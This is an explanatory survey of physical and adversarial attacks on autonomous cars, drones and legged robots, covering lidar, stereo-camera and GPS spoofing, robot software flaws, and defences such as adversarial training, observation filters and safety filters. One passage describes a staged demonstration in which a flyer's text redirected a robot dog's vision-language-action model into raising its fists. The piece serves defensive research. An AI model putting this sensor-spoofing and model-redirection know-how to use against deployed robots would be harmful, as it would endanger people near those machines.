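Commercial cars are easier to test than most working robots because researchers can rent or borrow them. Tests of their sign-recognition systems show how well a laboratory attack works on a finished product, although these systems are not reinforcement-learning policies. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered speed-limit signs that misled one commercial car, and presented this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

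Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They put printed stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide them from the cars' cameras, then drove past at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They designed the stickers using publicly available networks because they had no access to the cars' own networks.

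Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both on the same car, hid the stop sign in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where researchers had mostly tested the attacks on other academic networks. The successful attacks exploited a weakness in the car's sensing, specifically in the network that interprets the camera image.

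Part of the reason for the low success rate may be that three of the four cars remember a sign until they have passed it. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still registered it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera might detect it. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, then

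$$\Pr(\text{sign stays hidden})=p^{\,n},\qquad \Pr(\text{false sign registers})=1-(1-p)^n$$

Because of this memory, an attack that hides the sign must work at every such moment, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once. With 20 such moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall in only 12% of passes, while a false-sign attack that works just 10% of the time at each one succeeds in 88%.

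Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that missed the stop signs had it and the car that resisted every attack did not. Three runs are also too few to show that a combination is safe, since an attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so they did not test whether a missed sign would lead to a collision.

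### Lidar and depth cameras

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, carried an attack through to a collision. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and an attacker can overwrite the true measurements by shining other lasers at the sensor. Earlier demonstrations on moving vehicles had been limited to about walking pace. Sato and colleagues aimed from the roadside at a car travelling at 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away.

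One attack hid an object from a car's lidar with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, the assumed braking distance. At 60 km/h, a car covers the 90 metres before that point in about five seconds. In a separate test, a vehicle driven by the open-source program Autoware failed to detect an obstacle the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock car.

The sensor was vulnerable, and the driving software did not compensate for it. The attack assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) extended lidar spoofing to a mobile robot. It describes its attack as the first in the real world on such a robot's estimate of its own position during long-distance travel.

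Stereo cameras have a different weakness, which a team led by Sara Rampazzi demonstrated in University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). These systems use two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so the program finds matching points and calculates the distance *Z* from the shift *d*:

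$$Z=\frac{f\,b}{d}$$

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels and *b* is the distance between the cameras. Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels and *b* is 0.12 metres. An object 12 metres away then shifts by 10 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5 and 15 pixels match almost as well. Those shifts correspond to 24 and 8 metres, so the program may choose any of the three distances.

Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, using simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site.

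Repeating a pattern is not always enough to cause a large error in the distance reading. In one test in *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away, and the reading was nearly correct at 7.1 metres. Rampazzi's team found that a small pattern could work if it was in the right place, but the university's account gives no success rate.

The weak point here is the depth calculation. A policy that brakes because an obstacle seems close is responding correctly to its observations. Training it to ignore such readings could make it hit real obstacles, so it is better to fix the depth calculation.

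### Interference with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation provides the clearest evidence of hostile interference with vehicles in service. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver may report a wrong position without warning. Spoofing more closely resembles the attacks on policies, which also supply false but believable observations.

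The United Nations' aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. These figures do not show a trend because one counts events and the other counts flights.

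GPS spoofing also affects ships. A Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships identified 22 spoofing hot spots (RNTF, *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots*, 2026). RNTF, which campaigns for more resilient navigation, discusses the study alongside the grounding of the MSC Antonia off Jeddah in May 2025, but this does not establish that spoofing caused the grounding. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a January 2026 interference episode involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach.

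False or missing position data does not always lead to an accident. In November 2026, interference caused position sensing to fail during a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, Finland, but the crew had another way to land. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that the aircraft climbed away, changed runway and direction of approach, and still landed on time.

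The evidence about who was responsible is mostly circumstantial. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) attributes interference with Dutch aviation on 9 November to what was probably a Russian naval ship. For the jamming over Stockholm later that month, a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship that had switched off its tracking signal.

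These incidents involved satellite receivers, not learned policies, and the interference was not tailored to any particular controller. They matter most for outdoor robots and drones, including those with a navigation policy like the one Jung and colleagues studied. They are not relevant to a walking robot that does not use satellite positions.

### Software flaws that give outsiders control

The computer was the weak point in the best-known robot-security cases. The table shows three from Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

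| Robot | Access an outsider needed | What the outsider could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU humanoid | Bluetooth range | Control the computer that runs its movement, cameras and speakers | Cloud service corrected in July; firmware released in September reportedly blocks the attack |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 four-legged robot | Connection to the robot's internal Wi-Fi | Steer it, watch its cameras, change its sensors and trigger its emergency stop | None reported |
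| Shark robot vacuums | A digital certificate extracted from one vacuum | Send commands to other vacuums in the same cloud region | Cloud service corrected in July |

The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate routes to full control of the G1, one of which starts over Bluetooth. Olivier Laflamme, who published the Bluetooth attack, had already disclosed two flaws in Unitree's Go2 robot dog in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026). OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another Go2 flaw, from October, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and no known exploitation.

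On 2 December, a group called the Robotic Hacking Community launched a database of publicly disclosed security flaws. Of the 255 that were specific to robots, an attacker could exploit 167 over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 had a confirmed fix. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, but that figure is not a count of attacks or injuries.

None of these flaws depends on how the robot's policy responds to unusual observations. Making the policy more robust would not protect a robot if an attacker can replace or bypass the policy.

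### From a weak policy to an injured person

For an attack on a policy's observations to hurt someone, five things have to be true:

1. The policy has a harmful response to some input.
2. An attacker can produce that input.
3. Someone has a motive to do so.
4. Nothing downstream stops the resulting action.
5. The result is serious.

There is strong evidence that attacks can make policies respond harmfully. ANYmal lost its balance when its tilt readings were off by up to 3° and it received hostile speed commands, and attacks on simulated robots exposed similar weaknesses in many other policies. Each new policy still needs its own test, because these results don't show that every policy is vulnerable to attacks within realistic limits.

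Good evidence that perception failures can have serious results also exists, mainly from cars. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) cites a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a self-driving Uber's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona. It presents both as failures of robustness, not as attacks. Most robots carry far less energy than a car. A 1,500 kg car at 60 km/h has about 208,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 50 kg robot whose body drops half a metre releases about 245 joules. The falling robot could still injure someone underneath it, but car crashes are a poor guide to how severe the injury would be.

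Whether an attacker can produce the harmful input depends on the sensor. Sato and colleagues did so with lidar at road speeds, and printed patterns can mislead cameras. The tilt estimate of a walking robot is much harder to control from outside. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers, found that attacks on inertial sensors with sound or electromagnetic signals need close range and precise alignment. Background noise, shielding and the way the sensor is mounted can disrupt them. To reproduce the ANYmal attack, the attacker would also have to control the robot's speed commands and make the sensor errors follow its movements.

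The protection provided by later stages of the driving system varies even more. Real driving systems combine several sensors, smooth their estimates and ignore some implausible results. An object that an attacker removes from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines sensors. Many of the others might fail on a complete vehicle, but the lack of tests is not evidence that they would.

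The review does not cover systems in which one network maps sensor data directly to driving actions. A learned walking policy is similar because it sends joint targets straight to simple motor controllers, which leaves little opportunity to catch a bad action. An emergency stop may not help, since a legged robot usually needs power to stay upright.

The weakest premise is that someone would want to attack a robot this way. Interference with satellite navigation shows that some people will attack sensors on a large scale, but one transmitter can affect many aircraft and ships at once and may serve a military purpose. Someone might attack a robot to sabotage a business, extort money or hurt a particular person, but there is no comparable record of anyone doing so by manipulating a policy's observations. Manufacturers cannot rely on the absence of such a record, because motives can change after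 a robot is sold while the policy's weakness remains.

### Would an attacker choose an easier method?

An attacker who can alter a robot's inputs often has simpler options than crafting false sensor readings. Someone with full control of a G1's computer can command its movements without working out which false readings would make it fall. Someone who only wants to stop a robot can block its path or cover its camera. Software attacks may also be getting easier. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) argues that people without years of expertise can use AI agents to find flaws in consumer robots.

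This objection is convincing for attacks that write false numbers into the policy's input. A company with a limited security budget should fix an open Bluetooth connection before it trains its policy against false tilt readings. The objection is weaker for attacks that do not need access to the computer.

Changing what a robot sees can change how it behaves. At a security conference in Taiwan, researchers from VicOne showed a robot dog a picture of a smiling woman, which normally prompted it to make a heart gesture. When they placed a flyer containing large text about combat in front of the picture, the robot raised its fists instead, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026). The weakness was in the vision-language-action model, which read the flyer correctly but changed the robot's behaviour in response. This was a staged demonstration by a company that specializes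 in robot security, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues make the more general point that an attacker may only need to change information the model relies on. But a flyer cannot directly affect a walking policy that receives no images.

An attacker who controls one sensor also has far less than full control of the robot. A spoofer can give an aircraft a false position but cannot directly move its controls. Similarly, a robot's maker might authenticate every motor command but leave the link from one sensor unprotected. An attacker who reached that link could cause harm only through the policy's response to false readings, so the policy's robustness would matter.

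Some harmful inputs can occur without an attacker. Rampazzi notes that patterns like the ones her team used "can also happen naturally", as in the stripes of a fence. ANYmal's ordinary tilt error was nearly as large as the one that unbalanced it under attack. If natural errors can trigger the same response, the weakness is a safety problem even if nobody ever exploits it.

However, natural errors are not chosen to do harm. In the simulated tests on walking robots, random noise did far less damage than the strongest attacks of the same size. So although an attack can reveal a weakness that ordinary errors might also trigger, its success rate is weak evidence of how often they would. Estimating that frequency requires measuring the errors that robots encounter in use.

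## Tests of defended policies

Shi and colleagues hardened ANYmal's policy by training it further against an adversary, then trained new adversaries to attack the result. Other researchers add a penalty during training, clean up the observations before the policy uses them, or check the actions it chooses. A defence that survives existing attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that learn a model of how the world changes, cites earlier studies in which a defence's apparent robustness depended strongly on how researchers tested it. A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed or retrained against that particular defence.

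### Penalties for abrupt changes in action

The penalty that Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020 discourages abrupt changes in action. It is an extra term in the loss, the number that training reduces and that normally falls as the expected return rises:

$$L(\pi)=L_{\text{RL}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\right]$$

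The program runs the policy in a simulator and, for each state the policy reaches, estimates how much a false observation within ε could change the action. It then adjusts the network to increase reward and reduce that change, with the weight λ setting the balance between them. If λ is zero, training does not account for attacks. A very large λ favors a policy that takes the same action whatever the sensor readings are, so false readings have no effect but the robot cannot walk.

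Two later methods change what the penalty measures. RADIAL trains the policy on the pessimistic case in which an attack makes good actions as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as ε allows. WocaR-RL estimates the worst-case return of each action and favours actions that keep it high. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that all three methods reduce an upper limit on how much an attack can lower the return. The limits for RADIAL and WocaR-RL also contain the 2020 penalty, which helps explain why adding that penalty to either method had improved its results.

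Researchers usually choose λ by training with several values and keeping the best. Andam and colleagues instead set a minimum *d* for the worst-case return and let training adjust λ:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \left[J(\pi)+\lambda\left(J_{\text{wc}}(\pi)-d\right)\right]$$

*J* is the ordinary return and *J*<sub>wc</sub> is the return under the worst attack. λ rises when the worst-case return drops below *d*, making robustness count for more, and falls when the return is above *d*. The true worst-case return is unknown, so the program uses the upper limits from the proofs instead, and the method is only as good as those limits.

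### Training against an adversary

In alternating training, the policy and an adversary take turns learning. The policy can learn to avoid situations where a false reading would be disastrous, which it does not learn from a penalty on abrupt actions. However, alternating training needs more simulation. For the simulated HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues used 10 million steps for alternating training, 5 million for the same basic algorithm with a smoothness penalty, and 1 million for their own method, VALT, which needs no separately trained adversary.

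A very strong adversary can also stop the policy from learning. If every action leads to a fall, the policy can't learn from the rewards which action was better. Li and colleagues explain that the strongest adversary also sharply lowers the return of policies that lie between a poor solution and a better one, so training gets stuck at the poor one. In a simple example, this happened to about a third of the starting policies. Their method, BAR-PPO, combines ordinary training with training against an adversary that changes the policy's actions as much as possible, rather than one that minimizes its return.

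Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the attack's strength to the situation. Let *Q* be the return that the best possible policy could expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Their rule allows an attack only if

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

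Suppose an action normally leads to a return of 100 and the worst attack reduces it to 20. With α set to 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 achievable. A large error may satisfy this rule on open ground, but only a small one does on a narrow bridge. Since the best policy is unknown, the program estimates these returns with a slightly older copy of the policy.

In Schott and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, policies trained at one fixed attack strength were robust near that strength but much less so against considerably weaker or stronger attacks. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, and training with the adjustable attack did better still and gave a higher ordinary return. A policy trained only against 3° tilt errors may therefore need testing at 1° as well as at 5°. The study used three training runs for each setting. Its main comparison used a gradient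 attack, so an adversary trained against the finished policies might find weaknesses that these tests missed.

### From old attacks to adaptive ones

The table compares returns under the maximal action difference attack of 2020 with returns under adversaries trained against each finished policy. The rows for VALT-SOFT, a version of VALT, come from Nakanishi and colleagues, and the rest come from Li and colleagues. Both groups report results for a typical training run of each defence, and Li and colleagues use the median of 17 runs. The last column gives the lowest return under any of the trained adversaries.

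| Simulated robot | ε | Defence | Ordinary return | Old attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.05 | None | 4,662 | 4,507 | 336 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | Smoothness penalty (2020) | 4,875 | 4,833 | 997 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | WocaR (2022) | 4,226 | 4,373 | 1,064 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | BAR-PPO (2025) | 4,732 | 4,750 | 2,699 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | VALT-SOFT (2025) | 5,604 | 5,579 | 4,981 |
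| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | None | 5,048 | 918 | −213 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | Smoothness penalty (2020) | 4,780 | 3,759 | 1,443 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | WocaR (2022) | 4,723 | 4,543 | 2,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | BAR-PPO (2025) | 4,837 | 4,729 | 3,181 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | VALT-SOFT (2025) | 5,881 | 5,448 | 3,584 |
| Ant | 0.15 | None | 5,381 | 1,768 | −3,107 |
| Ant | 0.15 | Smoothness penalty (2020) | 5,367 | 5,114 | 2,355 |
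| Ant | 0.15 | WocaR (2022) | 4,069 | 3,689 | 1,830 |
| Ant | 0.15 | BAR-PPO (2025) | 5,024 | 4,843 | 2,825 |
| Ant | 0.15 | VALT-SOFT (2025) | 6,719 | 5,287 | 3,684 |

On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty preserved 99% of the return under the old attack but only 20% under an adaptive one. The penalty trains the policy to reduce the same change in action that the old attack tries to increase, so passing this test mostly shows that training achieved its objective. An adversary that plans ahead can do more damage with a series of small changes in action, each timed for when the robot is most vulnerable.

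The 2025 defences are clearly better, but the adaptive attacks still reduced BAR-PPO's return by 34% to 44% on these three robots. Trained adversaries are also not always the strongest attackers. On Ant, a gradient attack that used VALT-SOFT's own critic cut the policy's return to 2,757, lower than any of the four trained adversaries did.

A defence can look strong or weak depending on the algorithm used to train the adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues tested a Walker2d policy that was trained with a smoothness penalty and had a return of 4,323 without attack. Its return stayed at or above 3,967 under random noise, three gradient attacks and two adversaries trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes a policy in small steps. Two adversaries trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and rewards varied behaviour, cut the return to 293 and 281.

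The adversaries had the same ε and the same goal, so the policy had been weak all along. The adversaries trained with PPO had probably settled on a poor strategy and stopped improving. The first SAC result has a standard deviation of 900 over 20 episodes, which is consistent with 19 almost immediate failures and one nearly normal walk.

PPO adversaries can also do more damage than SAC adversaries. On Hopper, a policy with the same kind of defence kept a return of 3,686 against one of the SAC adversaries but only 1,528 against the corresponding PPO adversary. A tester who used only one algorithm would have wrongly passed one of these two policies.

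### Selective attacks in humanoid training

If an adversary interferes at every step, the policy may learn to move timidly all the time. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tried to avoid this by charging the adversary for each step it attacked:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\left(r^{\text{adv}}_t-\mu\,b_t\right)\right],\qquad b_t\in\{0,1\}$$

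The adversary received a reward, *r*<sup>adv</sup>, when the robot tilted, spun, bounced or fell. On each step it attacked, it set *b* to 1 and incurred a penalty of μ. It could alter the robot's sensor readings, terrain map, motor commands and motor response, which is a broader threat than false observations alone. It also received information that the policy lacked, such as the true speed of the robot's body.

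In simulation, the adversary rarely disturbed the robot on flat ground, but as the robot approached stairs, the adversary made a few changes that caused a fall. In undisturbed conditions, policies trained against this selective adversary performed better than policies trained against one that attacked at every step. Training against constant attacks also gave worse results there than domain randomization did. Performance was best when μ, the penalty for attacking, was about 0.1, and fell at higher values because the adversary attacked too rarely for the policy to learn much.

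Policies trained with domain randomization alone never succeeded under the selective attack, while those trained against that attack succeeded 95.7% of the time. The second result is stronger evidence if the test used a new adversary trained against the finished policy than if it reused the adversary from training.

The researchers then compared two walking policies on a real Unitree G1, with 20 trials of each policy on each surface.

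| Surface | Domain randomization | Selective adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Overall, the success rate rose from 64% to 90%. The improvements on slopes and stairs are probably not due to chance, but those on gravel, sand and grass could each be chance when considered alone. The new policy tripped and slipped less often, and it coped better with thin ridges between surfaces, ridges that the robot's terrain map tended to miss. In a separate test, a policy trained in the same way completed a 48-second dance, while one trained with randomization lost its balance after 26 seconds.

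These trials are good evidence that selective adversarial training helps with natural disturbances. They did not include attacks on the real robot's sensors, so they do not show how the robot would respond to a deliberate attack.

### Recovering the state from corrupted sensors

Another defence, *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives a drone's policy a corrected description of the drone's state instead of raw sensor data. Its training has two stages, both in simulation.

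In the first stage, a "teacher" network receives the drone's sensor-based state together with facts that only the simulator knows: which sensor is under attack, how large the error is and how long it lasts. It compresses these into a short summary with an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the policy learns to fly using that summary. A real drone would not have the simulator's facts, so in the second stage a "student" network learns to produce the same summary from the last 200 time steps of sensor-based data. Its loss is

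$$L_{\text{student}}=\lVert l_t-\bar l_t\rVert^2+\lVert a(l_t)-a(\bar l_t)\rVert^2+L_{\text{attack}}$$

where *l* is the student's summary, *l̄* is the teacher's, and *a* is the action the policy chooses from each. The last term penalizes the student for misidentifying the type of attack. The history matters because a false GPS position that drifts away may look plausible at any one moment but not when compared with 200 steps of motion.

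The table compares ARMOR with RARL, an older method that trains a policy against an adversary. A mission succeeded if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal.

| Test | ARMOR: succeeded | ARMOR: crashed | RARL: succeeded | RARL: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS attack | 87% | 0% | 82% | 0% |
| Gyroscope attack | 83% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Slowly growing GPS error | 80.7% | 0% | 63.2% | 18.4% |
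| Trained on GPS attacks, tested on gyroscope attacks | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Trained on gyroscope attacks, tested on GPS attacks | 70% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Trained on GPS attacks, tested on gyroscope and accelerometer attacks together | 50% | 10% | 0% | 75% |

ARMOR's advantage was small against familiar attacks and large against unfamiliar ones. The larger advantage is encouraging because nobody can train a drone on every possible attack. But the attacks followed preset patterns, such as a steady drift or an oscillation, and the tests used one simulated quadcopter. Dash and colleagues did not train an adversary against ARMOR itself. An attacker with a copy of the student network could search for sensor histories that cause errors in its output.

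The defence also protects only one of the routes an attacker could use. Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *ASGARD*, tested ARMOR against an attacker who changes commands after the policy has issued them. ARMOR completed 50% of missions and crashed in 36% when one of the four commands was corrupted, and completed none when all four were. ASGARD adds a network that corrects commands just before they reach the motors, and completed 95% of missions in the first case and 67% in the second. ASGARD relies on the attacker being unable to alter the defence's networks, which are kept in read-only memory.

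### Filtering and flagging odd observations

Retraining a policy takes a lot of computation, so some defences instead process each observation before the policy receives it. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library and benchmark for comparing these methods. It tests all 192 combinations of six trained policies, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence settings (including no defence). The tasks were landing a simulated spacecraft and driving on a simulated highway. Each combination ran for 600 episodes across five values of ε from 0 to 0.05.

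The score is the average return across those values of ε divided by the return without an attack or defence, so 1 means normal performance. A negative score means the policy typically lost points in a task where it normally gains them. The table shows four of the results.

| Defence | Lander, DQN policy, single-step attack | Lander, SAC policy, repeated attack | Highway, DQN policy, repeated attack | Highway, SAC policy, repeated attack |
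|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Average of last 3 observations | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Median of last 5 observations | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Added random noise | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Clipping of outliers | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Attack detector | −2.02 | −0.63 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

DQN, or deep Q-learning, is an algorithm for policies that choose among a few distinct actions. The SAC policies used continuous controls.

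Averaging gave the largest improvement, raising one lander's score from 0.59 to 0.75. However, it roughly halved the score of the SAC highway policy, which the attacks barely affected. The drop apparently occurred because that policy relied on up-to-date observations. This is a serious exception to Mohan and colleagues' conclusion, from the same tests, that averaging consistently performs well.

The detector and the outlier filter did more harm than the attacks in several cases. The detector compares each observation with recent ones and replaces any that look unusual with the last one that seemed normal. A spacecraft's height and speed change quickly as it lands. If the detector wrongly flags those changes as an attack, the policy keeps acting on an old reading while the craft descends.

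A perfect score can also be misleading. The highway policy trained with PPO scored 1.000 under every attack and defence. A policy that hardly responds to its observations would get the same result but be useless in traffic that required a response.

RoAd-RL calculates each attack from the policy alone and applies the defence afterwards, so the attacks are not adaptive. An attacker who knew about an averaging filter could hold a false reading steady, which the filter would not remove. The benchmark also does not yet include adversarial training. It is more useful for finding defences that damage normal operation than for showing which ones would stop a determined attacker.

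An attacker can also defeat a detector by making false data look normal, as Franzmeyer and colleagues did with illusory attacks. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, the replay attack, in which the attacker feeds the robot genuine sensor data recorded earlier. A detector that only checks whether each sensor's statistics look normal will not flag the replayed data.

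### Safety filters and the sensors they read

A safety filter leaves the policy alone and changes only actions that look unsafe. One common design uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. For a robot approaching a wall, *h* could be its distance from the wall. The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

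$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-c)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<c<1$$

If *c* is 0.1, the robot may cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance to the wall in each step. At 2 metres from the wall it can move up to 0.2 metres closer, and at 1 metre only 0.1. If the distance is correct and the robot can always carry out the command, it never hits the wall.

Suppose an attacker adds 3 metres to the distance reading. At a true distance of 2 metres, the filter allows a step of 0.5 metres. At 0.3 metres, it allows a step of 0.33 metres, and the robot hits the wall. Every action passes the check because the filter uses the same false distance as the policy. A filter like this can correct the policy's bad decisions when the sensor data is accurate, but it offers little protection when both depend on the same corrupted sensor.

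Tan and colleagues address this by giving the filter duplicate sensors, without assuming that any particular one is reliable. The designer assumes that an attacker can corrupt at most *s* of the *p* sensor readings. For every group of *p* − *s* readings, the filter checks whether some state could explain the group's recent history, given the robot's commands, its laws of motion and a limit on normal noise. With eight readings and up to two corrupted, there are 28 groups to check. Each consistent group gives a plausible state, and the action must be safe for all of these states. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) uses the same condition because any of the plausible states could be the true one.

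In the wall example, suppose a second sensor correctly reports 2 metres while the corrupted one reports 5. The filter does not have to determine which is right, because it limits the approach to 0.2 metres, which satisfies the rule for both distances. The robot may move more slowly than necessary, but it stays safe as long as the true distance is among the plausible ones.

Sometimes no action is safe for every plausible state. For example, one reading might require a drone between two boundaries to move left, while another requires it to move right. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues handled such cases by commanding the drone to hold zero velocity. The filter kept the aircraft safe under emulated sensor attacks in simulation and on a real drone. In their proof, they assume that a safe action always exists, which they say is hard to verify in general. Some attacks leave the drone at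 risk whatever it does.

The method covers movement in a horizontal plane and relies on the autopilot's inner controller to keep the drone level, but it does not protect that controller from a false tilt reading. The fallback, holding zero velocity, works only if the drone's velocity estimate is correct. Choosing a fallback is harder for a walking robot, which cannot hover and may fall if the filter freezes its joints in the middle of a step.

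Duplicate sensors help only if one attack cannot corrupt them all. One transmitter can spoof two GPS receivers on the same drone, and a sound that disturbs one inertial unit may disturb another of the same model. Sensors based on different physical principles, with separate data links, are harder to corrupt with one attack. For example, a camera's measurements of motion over the ground could be inconsistent with a false GPS position. The filter's software also needs protection, since an intruder who controls the computer could alter both readings or switch the filter off.

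### What robustness costs

Li and colleagues' simulated robots lost much of their ordinary return when trained directly against the strongest adversary, but BAR-PPO largely avoided this loss. Its ordinary return was higher than the undefended policy's on Hopper and Walker2d, 4% lower on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant. The large losses therefore came mainly from how the policies learned, and robustness does not require them.

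The loss in return when there is no attack still varies between tasks. Nakanishi and colleagues found almost no loss for their method, VALT, on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. But on HalfCheetah, an undefended policy earned 10,985, while the version of VALT with the best worst-case return earned 6,027, a loss of 45%. Random noise within the same ε nearly removed this difference, reducing the returns to 6,411 and 5,900. Much of the undefended policy's advantage therefore depended on perfect sensors, which no real robot has. On Ant, the same kind of noise cut the undefended policy's return from 6,583 to 996, but VALT-SOFT's only from 6,719 to 6,552.

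Average returns can hide excessive caution. Schott and colleagues show such caution in a small grid where an agent must pass dangerous squares to reach a goal. When the agent plans for the worst attack allowed under a large limit on attack strength, it never goes near the goal. A delivery robot that behaved this way would stay safe from attack by making no deliveries, and it might create new hazards, for instance by stopping in a doorway that people need to use.

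Adversarial training can also make a policy less robust to changes that no one designed as attacks. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) studied policies that learn from raw, high-dimensional input such as images, and found that ordinarily trained policies were more robust than policies from the leading adversarial training methods when the input changed in more natural ways. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a limit on how well certified adversarial training generalizes.

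This is probably because the training covers only small changes to each pixel. Making an image 10% brighter moves a pixel from 200 to 220 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is 20 times the limit of 1/255 in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' Atari experiments. The newer method in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) has the same restriction. Its learner must know the limit on changes, ε, or an upper bound on it, and its threat model excludes changes to an image's content that exceed ε.

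*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) reports simulations in which drones had to avoid moving obstacles while receiving false satellite positions, an attack that none of the policies had met in training. The best existing robust method completed about 20 to 24% of missions, fewer than a policy with no defence. The researchers' new policy completed 99 to 100%. They had trained it against gradually stronger gradient attacks while keeping the errors in its predicted returns similar from one stage to the next.

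In contrast to Korkmaz's results, adversarial training helped both the humanoid and ANYmal on difficult natural ground. This may be because their adversaries altered quantities that vary in real use, such as body tilt and motor response, whereas a limit on pixel changes has little to do with changes in lighting or viewpoint. The robots, tasks and training methods also differed, so the comparison does not establish this explanation.

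### The minimum a defence should pass

Shi and colleagues' work on ANYmal comes closest to a complete test because it included new adversaries, realistic limits and a real robot. However, it covered only one main policy. Li and colleagues attacked defences across 17 training runs, but only in simulation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues counted their hardware trials but did not attack the robot during them.

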